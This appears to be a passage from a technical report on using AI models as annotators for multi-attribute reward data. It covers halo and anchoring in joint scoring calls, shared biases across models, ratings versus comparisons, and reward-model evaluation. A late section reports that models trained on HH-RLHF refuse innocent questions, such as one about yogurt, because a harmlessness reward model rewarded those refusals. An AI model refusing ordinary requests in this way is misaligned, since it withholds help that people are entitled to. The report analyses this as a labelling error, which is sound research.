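Suppose a model rates a response 2 or 4 for helpfulness, each half the time. In a separate call, the response's correctness score averages 3. In a joint call, the correctness score might average 3.5 after a 4 and 2.5 after a 2. The overall average is still 3, but random error in the helpfulness score now carries over to the correctness score, giving the two a covariance of 0.5 that has nothing to do with the response.

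Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found signs of this effect, which they call anchoring. GPT-4 scored summaries of news articles on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one answer. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores.

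That comparison probably overstates the effect of anchoring. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything else. GPT-4's scores might also have correlated strongly in separate calls, if the same overall assessment of a summary influenced each score.

A second experiment avoids both problems by varying where coherence appears in the answer. When GPT-3.5 scored coherence first, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.400 with the experts'. The correlation was 0.391 when coherence came second, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came fourth. Position evidently matters, but much less than one might infer from the figure of 0.979.

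### One call per criterion or one for all

The best test of whether joint calls blur attributes is *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected pairs of responses to questions about images and had people compare each pair on several criteria, one at a time. The criteria included completeness, factuality and clarity for open-ended questions, and logic and conciseness for reasoning problems. In 315 of the 425 pairs, people preferred one response on at least one criterion and the other response on another.

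Four models then judged the pairs twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with a joint call. The joint prompt told them to analyse each criterion independently. Xiong and colleagues report three measures:

- accuracy, the share of single judgements that match the human label;
- trade-off sensitivity, the share of discordant pairs on which the model favours different responses for at least two criteria that people also split on;
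- conflict matching, the share of conflicts between two criteria on which the model gets both judgements right.

Each cell gives the percentage with separate calls, followed by the percentage with a joint call.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflict matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 69.6 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 38.8 | 44.9 → 26.4 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 69.8 → 63.2 | 84.4 → 58.7 | 55.2 → 34.5 |
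| GPT-5, open-ended | 68.5 → 70.4 | 62.6 → 60.7 | 38.5 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 77.4 → 79.6 | 78.9 → 82.6 | 56.6 → 61.6 |
| o4-mini, open-ended | 69.7 → 68.8 | 64.6 → 58.7 | 43.1 → 40.1 |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 80.9 → 75.6 | 83.5 → 77.1 | 65.8 → 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, open-ended | 63.7 → 67.1 | 66.5 → 62.6 | 37.9 → 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 73.1 → 71.0 | 75.9 → 56.9 | 52.3 → 40.2 |

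Trade-off sensitivity fell in seven of the eight cases. A judge that chose at random on every criterion would score at least 50% on this measure and 25% on conflict matching. GPT-4o's joint answers on open-ended questions scored below 50% on trade-off sensitivity and barely above 25% on conflict matching, so it usually picked the same response on all the conflicting criteria. Accuracy can rise despite this problem. Gemini's accuracy on open-ended questions rose by 3.4 points with a joint call, while its trade-off sensitivity fell by 3.9 points.

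In one example of this blurring, a user asked for the age of a man in a picture as a single ten-year bracket. The first response gave a single bracket but invented a detail about period clothing. The second was faithful to the picture but gave a range across two decades. When o4-mini judged each attribute in a separate call, it preferred the first response for completeness and the second for factuality, as people had. When it judged both in one call, it preferred the first on both. It justified its factuality choice by saying that the second response had ignored the instruction to give one bracket, which is a complaint about completeness.

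GPT-5 is the exception, as its accuracy and conflict matching improved on both tasks. Seeing the whole list of criteria may help a model work out what belongs under each one. GPT-5 is also the newest of the four models, so joint calls may be less harmful now than they were for GPT-4o, though one model is weak evidence for a trend.

Even with separate calls, none of the 25 models in the benchmark correctly resolved half of the conflicts on open-ended questions. Xiong and colleagues had deliberately made the benchmark hard by discarding pairs on which three strong models agreed about overall quality.

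Written reasoning also helps annotators tell attributes apart, at least when the model is small. Turning on reasoning raised an 8-billion-parameter InternVL model's trade-off sensitivity on open-ended questions from 44.7% to 62.1%, but a 38-billion-parameter version gained only 2.4 points. Developers who save money by having a small annotator give scores without reasoning, as Melikidze and colleagues did, should therefore check that it can still tell attributes apart.

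### Newer models on text

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a similar comparison on text in September 2026, using the three low-priced models mentioned earlier. They had human labels for nine sets of material, including student essays, dialogues and 90 *HelpSteer2* responses. Testing each model on each set gave 27 comparisons between separate and joint calls. In 16 of them, the two methods' accuracies were within 5 points of each other, and seven were inconclusive.

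The other four showed clear differences. Joint calls raised accuracy by about 6 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on essays by English learners, but lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on long answers to questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on *HelpSteer2*. The *HelpSteer2* difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, so there is little reason to pay for them based on accuracy alone.

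But accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model separates attributes. On the learner essays, Luna's accuracy with a joint call rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 7.8% to 19.4% on phraseology, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Its separate scores had been much too harsh overall. If the joint call pulled all the scores towards a common level, the cohesion scores could have become less accurate while the others improved. A halo effect would then have raised average accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch don't report how often the models recognised a conflict between attributes, so their results don't contradict *Multi-Crit*.

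The *HelpSteer2* figures are discouraging in either setup. With separate calls, the three models matched the human score exactly between 39% and 55% of the time. A constant guess that ignored the response matched it 60% of the time. Exact matching is harsh on a model that is consistently one point too strict, but agreement measured with weighted kappa was also low. It averaged 0.31 between the models and the human labels, and 0.66 among the models themselves. (These averages include the decision model Jev.)

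Rao and Callison-Burch point out that some of the disagreement may come from flawed labels, because *HelpSteer2*'s correctness scores track helpfulness so closely. A model that judged correctness perfectly would then disagree with some of those scores. The models also worked from rewritten criteria, not the guidelines that the human annotators had followed.

### Measuring halo in essay scores

Sunkavalli measured halo directly. The 12 models in this audit scored 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies in a single call. Sunkavalli then fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from three main things: the essay's general quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The difference between the actual and the predicted score is the residual, and

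residual halo = average correlation between the residuals of two competencies

taken over all ten pairs of competencies.

For example, suppose the predicted score for an essay is 120 points on every competency. If a judge gives it 160 on all five, all five residuals are positive. When this happens often, and other essays often get five negative residuals, the residuals correlate strongly. If the judge gives 160 for grammar and 80 for argument, those two residuals have opposite signs, which lowers the correlation.

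The statistic captures errors that an individual judge carries across attributes, but it mostly misses biases that all judges share. If every judge overrates essays with long words, the excess is included in the fitted model's estimate of those essays' quality and leaves no residual.

Residual halo averaged 0.264 across the 12 models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Whether the models show more halo than people depends on the comparison. Sunkavalli first compared the models' halo with that in trained human raters' scores for two sets of English essays, then had 11 of the models score those essays on the same traits.

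| Comparison | AI judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian essays (AI) against English essays (human) | Mean 0.264 | 0.00 to 0.07 in one set, 0.26 in the other |
| Same English essays, first set | Median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same English essays, second set | Median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The first comparison suggests that the models show at least as much halo as people. The others suggest that they show less, and Sunkavalli treats these as superseding the first. But the question remains open because the human figures changed so much between calculations. On the first set, they rose from almost nothing to 0.36 and 0.47 for the same raters. A likely reason is that the later calculation included 11 models and only two people, so "general quality" mostly reflected the models' ratings. A person who rated an essay higher than the models did would have positive residuals on every trait,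 and this would count as halo.

The test of separate calls doesn't depend on human raters. Six of the cheaper models rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays, with one call per competency. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models showed a decrease. Sunkavalli added this test after the planned experiments and calls it exploratory. The remaining halo can't come from anchoring, since each call leaves out the model's other scores. It presumably comes from an impression of the essay that the model forms anew in every call.

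These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to assistant responses, and Sunkavalli limits the findings to essays. The competencies in an essay rarely conflict the way helpfulness and harmlessness do. Judging an assistant's response can also require checking facts, which scoring an essay rarely does. The models had at most 100 tokens for each answer, so they couldn't reason before scoring. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because *Multi-Crit* used different material and models that explained their judgements, and still found that separate calls usually made models more sensitive to trade-offs.

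### When the overall question works as well

An AI annotator may give much the same judgement on every attribute, even when it scores each one in a separate call. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, had GPT-4.1 and two open models score 140 essays, nearly all by learners of English. The models scored ten aspects, such as complexity and logicality, with an independent prompt for each, and also gave an overall score. In some cases, a model's overall score predicted the human scores for an aspect better than its score for that aspect did.

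A developer who validates an AI annotator by correlating its scores with human scores could therefore approve a correctness score that actually measures overall quality. Bannò and colleagues attribute the problem partly to halo and partly to real correlation, since better writers tend to be better at everything. The human scores may contain halo too, because the raters had to give each essay an overall score before scoring the ten aspects, and their overall impression could have influenced the aspect scores.

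Bannò and colleagues propose a stricter test that compares each aspect's score with the same writer's average, so a model gets no credit for simply rating a good writer highly on every aspect. For instance, a writer who averages 6 and gets 4 for accuracy has a relative weakness in accuracy. On this test, the models tended to identify relative weaknesses better than a single human rater, while human raters were better at identifying relative strengths. So the separate prompts captured differences between aspects that the ordinary correlations had not shown.

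The same test would also work for responses to prompts. A developer could subtract each response's average score from its attribute scores, do the same with human specialists' scores, and check whether the results match. The subtraction would be used only to check the annotator, and the training data would keep the original scores.

### What this implies for *UltraFeedback*

*UltraFeedback* is the best-known attribute dataset labelled by AI. GPT-4 seems to have scored each of its four attributes in a separate assessment, which would rule out anchoring between attributes. But each assessment covered four responses at once, so the score for the fourth response depended on the scores for the first three. Scoring attributes separately doesn't prevent this anchoring between responses, which affects how they compare.

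The five-point scale may also have reduced accuracy. In Stureborg and colleagues' tests on news summaries, the average rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and the experts' was 0.339 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 0.428 on a scale from 1 to 10. A scale from 1 to 100 did worse than the ten-point scale. On the 100-point scale, GPT-4 used little of the range below 60 and strongly favoured a few values such as 90 and 95.

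Correlations between *UltraFeedback*'s four attributes are hard to interpret because its responses come from 17 models of very different ability. The scores should correlate strongly even if GPT-4 made no mistakes. Comparing responses from models of similar ability would remove much of this real correlation. Any remaining correlation would be better evidence of a halo effect, though it could still reflect real differences between individual answers.

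Errors in handling the data can matter as much as errors of judgement. Argilla, a labelling software company, found that some *UltraFeedback* responses had the highest possible overall score, 10, alongside a highly negative critique from GPT-4. Developers had already used the overall scores to choose preferred responses for training. Argilla rebuilt the preference pairs from the average of the attribute scores instead. If the dataset had contained only overall scores, Argilla would have had no critiques or attribute scores to check them against.

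GPT-4's own biases are harder to repair. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model rates as more probable. Summaries that GPT-4 scored 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.3, compared with 8.2 for those it scored 2. When experts gave the scores, the averages were 6.4 and 6.8. The gap was also larger for GPT-4 than for the experts on consistency and relevance, and slightly larger on fluency. A reward model trained on GPT-4's scores would probably reward predictable wording on several attributes at once.

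Training on overall judgements can also make a model worse at separating attributes. *Multi-Crit* included four judges that other researchers had fine-tuned on overall preferences. On reasoning problems, all four had lower trade-off sensitivity than the models they started from, and one fell from 66.1% to 22.0%. On open-ended questions, three of the four improved.

### Ratings or comparisons from an AI annotator

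AI ratings depend heavily on which model gives them. On Sunkavalli's scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient of the 12 models averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. All 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores, so the usual correlation check wouldn't have revealed the difference. A model update can also change how harsh the ratings are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

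A developer who rates half a dataset before such an update and half after it would train a reward model on two different scales. Comparisons avoid this problem because the harshness cancels out. With ratings, the developer can rescore a fixed sample after every update to detect such shifts. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes reliably, while the smallest change needed about 100.

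Comparisons, however, can be more vulnerable to superficial features than absolute scores are. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave worse responses features that appeal to AI judges but don't affect quality. This reversed about 35% of pairwise judgements, but only 9% of those based on absolute scores. A superficial difference may be the easiest thing to notice when a model sees two responses side by side, but too small to change their scores when it rates them one at a time.

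Superficial appeal distorts AI comparisons more than AI ratings, while changes in how severely the judge scores affect ratings more. Superficial appeal is the worse problem for multi-objective training, because a judge biased toward confident wording will favour the same response on every objective, and the labels won't show why. A developer can measure a change in severity with a small sample and correct for it.

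### The errors that recur in every call

Separate calls prevent anchoring between attributes, but the same model still makes every judgment. If it overrates predictable text, it can do so when judging both coherence and relevance. When five separate calls all favour the same response, their agreement may therefore come from a single bias rather than five independent pieces of evidence.

Many errors are common to several models, so using a different model for each attribute should remove only the biases peculiar to one model. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of seven sets and checked whether the other three models made the same ones. These models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of judgements with separate calls and 96.8% with joint calls. If the models' errors were independent, the figure would be about 50%. More expensive models from the same three companies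 repeated the wrong answer in 94.8% of judgements.

Some of these "errors" are debatable. In 72 of them, several people had scored the item, and they had disagreed in 62 of those cases. The models may also have shared a reasonable reading of criteria that the human raters had learned to apply differently. But whether or not the models were wrong, a developer who wants labels that match human judgement could not fix the mismatch with more calls or more models.

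Human labels might help with the second cause. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested the Decider, an open model whose training data includes *HelpSteer2*'s attribute scores. It matched 63.1% of the *HelpSteer2* labels, well above the other models but only 3 points above the constant guess. Some of the test items may also have been in its training data.

Constructed pairs are a better test, and they are cheap to run on an AI annotator. Separate calls and a joint call replace the two rating forms. If more confident wording raises the correctness score only in the joint call, anchoring is the likely cause and separate calls are worth the extra cost. If it raises the score in both kinds of call, separating them isn't enough and the developer needs a fact-checker.

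## Which labels train better models

An annotation error matters only if it affects the models trained on the labels. Researchers can check for such effects by measuring how accurately a reward model predicts which response people prefer overall, or how well a developer can control the trade-off between objectives by changing the weights. A reward model can predict overall preference accurately and still give the developer little control, because changing the weights has little effect if every output of the model follows overall preference. Most published evidence concerns overall preference.

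### *HelpSteer2* against older datasets

In June 2024, Wang and colleagues compared *HelpSteer2* with three older datasets by training the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on each. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs of responses. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
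| *HelpSteer2* | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| *HelpSteer* | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

*HelpSteer2* beat the original *HelpSteer* by 22.7 points, even though both have ratings from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes. It beat HH-RLHF, which has comparisons instead of ratings, by 14.9 points. HH-RLHF in turn beat the original *HelpSteer* by 7.8 points, so the rating format alone can't explain *HelpSteer2*'s lead. Compared with *HelpSteer*, *HelpSteer2* had more varied prompts, longer responses from more sources, more annotators per response, ratings given in sequence and filtering for agreement.

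The experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most. It also favoured *HelpSteer2* a little, because Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate on that dataset and reused it for the others. On a group of older tests, reported separately, *HelpSteer2* came last of the four with 66.5, and HH-RLHF came first with 68.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that models that do well on those tests were trained on data from the same sources. That may be true of HH-RLHF, but it doesn't obviously explain the original *HelpSteer*'s 67.7.

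### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences. Right after scoring two responses on the five attributes, the same annotators chose the response they preferred and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The ratings and preferences therefore cover the same prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or their preferences cancelled out, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

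The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the gap in helpfulness scores. But the preferences captured finer differences, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The regression models learned from ratings, and the Bradley-Terry models learned from preferences in three ways. One ignored the strength of preference and one used it as a margin. The third, a new method, multiplied the loss by it:

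loss = −m·log sigmoid(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Suppose annotators called a response much better and the model scores it 1 point higher than the other. The multiplied loss is 0.94. The margin version gives 2.13, because it treats a lead of 1 as far too small.

| Labels used for training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
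| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, strength as a multiplier | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with the multiplier | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings alone and the best trained on preferences alone are 0.3 points apart. A score near 93% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point, so this is a tie. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of a preference.

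Adding the other four attributes to helpfulness didn't improve accuracy either. To combine the five outputs, Wang and colleagues tried every set of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations, and kept the one that scored highest on RewardBench. One of those combinations uses helpfulness alone, so the five-attribute model's helpfulness output can't have scored above the best combination's 92.4. Learning the other attributes therefore either made that output slightly worse or made no difference beyond noise. This is evidence against the idea that verbosity scores help a reward model tell length from quality, at least when the ratings are this carefully made.

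Combining the two kinds of label may have helped a little. A model trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences scored 93.7, and extrapolating its parameters further in the direction the second stage had moved them raised the score to 94.1. When Wang and colleagues replaced the preferences in the second stage with comparisons derived from the ratings, the model scored 92.9, so the gain seems to come from information in the preferences that the ratings lack. Training in the opposite order gave only 92.2.

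But the gain from 93.0 to 93.7 is small, and the selection procedure makes it less certain. For each method, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints from each run and reported the best RewardBench score. They later learned that 42 prompts in the dataset overlapped with RewardBench, mostly through shared templates. Without those prompts, the combined model scored 93.3. (The joint model from Zhang and colleagues gained more from combining labels, but usually had extra data.)

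Written explanations didn't help. Models trained to compare two responses in words before naming the winner scored at most 88.4, while a version trained to just name the winner scored 90.0.

This is the closest thing to a controlled test of label type, but it varies only whether the label is a comparison or a rating. The preferences are for overall quality, and the guidelines settled the trade-offs in advance by ranking instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. The same people gave both kinds of label in one sitting, so an impression formed while rating could have carried over to the preference. Separate annotators might have produced labels that differed more.

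### From reward models to language models

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also includes a test of finished language models. Wang and colleagues trained one model with DPO on the preferences and another on comparisons derived from helpfulness ratings. They evaluated the models on two benchmarks in which a version of GPT-4 compares each model's responses with those of a fixed competitor.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
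|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on preferences | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO on converted ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |

The model trained on preferences did better on both benchmarks, while training on the converted ratings left the model worse than it started. A developer who plans to use DPO should therefore probably collect comparisons. The result isn't evidence against using ratings for regression, which doesn't require converting them.

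The choice of training algorithm made a much bigger difference. With the same reward model, training with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO gave a score of 58.6 on Arena Hard, while training with REINFORCE, another such algorithm, gave 85.0. Researchers who compare label types using different training methods could easily mistake an effect like this for an effect of the labels.

### How evaluation has changed since 2024

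Good reward models scored in the low 90s on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. Some of the benchmark's labels also came from GPT-4, which gave an advantage to models trained on GPT-4's judgements. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. Their model was at most 2.2 points behind on three parts of the benchmark's Chat-Hard category with human labels, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on three parts with GPT-4 labels.

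Researchers now use several harder benchmarks together. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested their diffusion reward models on *RewardBench 2* (2025), PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Switching to harder benchmarks can reorder models considerably. Two older reward models, Eurus-RM-7B and Starling-RM-34B, scored 82.8 and 82.7 on the original RewardBench, but 58.1 and 45.5 on RewardBench 2. The 2024 comparisons of label types might also give different results on the newer benchmarks.

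Researchers also check whether benchmark scores predict the quality of language models trained with the reward models, and the link can be weak. In one setting, *RewardBench 2* covers nine strong reward models whose benchmark scores run from 49.8 to 68.5. Language models trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark predicted best-of-N results somewhat better. (In best-of-N, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one.)

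*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the highest rank correlations among the three benchmarks it compared were 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. A lead of less than a point on RewardBench is therefore very weak evidence that one kind of label would train a better language model.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would collect per-objective comparisons and multi-attribute ratings on the same prompts and responses, at the same cost, then compare the Pareto fronts of the models trained on each. I know of no such experiment from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist.

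Wang and colleagues trained the same reward model design on both ratings and comparisons. But the ratings came from ArmoRM's collection and the comparisons were 273,000 pairs from an unrelated dataset, Tulu 3, so any difference between the two models could come from the data rather than the type of label. *AIR* (2025) systematically varies the instructions to an AI annotator, including whether the annotator scores one response at a time or compares several, how detailed its guidelines are and whether it explains its scores. It doesn't test separate per-objective comparisons against joint attribute ratings.

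Studies that do measure Pareto fronts tend to vary the training method and keep the labels fixed. Lee and colleagues, for example, gave every method the same reward models. Their results help a developer choose a training method, but not a kind of label.

### When reward models grade their own training

Annotation errors can also go unnoticed in a front, because researchers usually score it with the same reward models that guided training. Lee and colleagues summarise a front by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between a reference point and the front. For a single model and a reference point of zero, the hypervolume is the product of the model's two scores.

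Suppose annotators give assertive responses an extra point on both helpfulness and correctness. A model trained on these labels becomes assertive, while one trained on more careful labels doesn't. A researcher then scores both models with reward models trained on the biased labels.

| Model trained on | True helpfulness | True correctness | Scored helpfulness | Scored correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
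| Biased labels | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Careful labels | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The model trained on careful labels is actually better on both attributes, with a true hypervolume of 8.96 against 6 for the other model. But the reward models give the other model higher scores on both, so its measured hypervolume is 12 against 8.96. More training on the biased rewards could widen this apparent lead while making the responses worse.

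Lee and colleagues rescored their models' responses with new reward models and found that, at settings that favoured harmlessness, models trained on HH-RLHF refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness reward model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. Since the problem affected every training method, comparing the methods on the original rewards would not have exposed it.

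The error may even have created part of the trade-off that the fronts measure. The original helpfulness and harmlessness reward models ranked two responses the same way only 26.0% of the time on HH-RLHF and 26.1% on *BeaverTails*, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Lee and colleagues interpret this as conflict between the objectives. But HH-RLHF contains many ordinary requests, where helpfulness and harmlessness should conflict much less often than on *BeaverTails*' provocative prompts. The nearly equal figures suggest that some of the conflict on HH-RLHF comes from rewarding needless refusals.

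New reward models can detect annotation errors only if their own training labels don't contain the same errors. Treating reward models as the ground truth avoids this problem when comparing training methods, as one of the MODPO experiments does. But this setup can't show the effect of annotation errors, because it assumes there are none.

### What an independent test would need

The safest judges would be people who labelled neither training set, with different people for each objective. Where researchers can check an attribute without annotators, that check should replace human judgement. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, supports using human judges. It measured how well several benchmarks predicted the results of best-of-32 selection with 26 reward models, including human judgements of the selected responses. The study's own human-labelled benchmark predicted these results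 better than benchmarks labelled by GPT-4o.

The prompts should include ordinary requests as well as provocations, so that researchers can detect needless refusals. Researchers should also compare whole Pareto fronts instead of models trained with equal weights, because the same weight has a different effect on a Bradley-Terry reward than on a rating.

Judges could place the fronts on a common scale by comparing each model's responses with those of one fixed model, separately for each objective. If researchers trained five models on each kind of label and collected 500 comparisons per model on each of two objectives, they would need 10,000 judgements, or about 583 hours at the illustrative 3.5 minutes each. Each win rate would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the test could reliably detect only fairly large differences between models.

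Testing the reward models first on discordant pairs, where the two objectives favour different responses, would take less compute because it requires no language model training. New annotators would label the pairs on each objective, and researchers would check each reward model output against the matching label. If both outputs follow overall preference, both score the same response higher, so exactly one is wrong on every discordant pair. Their average accuracy would then be 50%, however well the reward model did on RewardBench.
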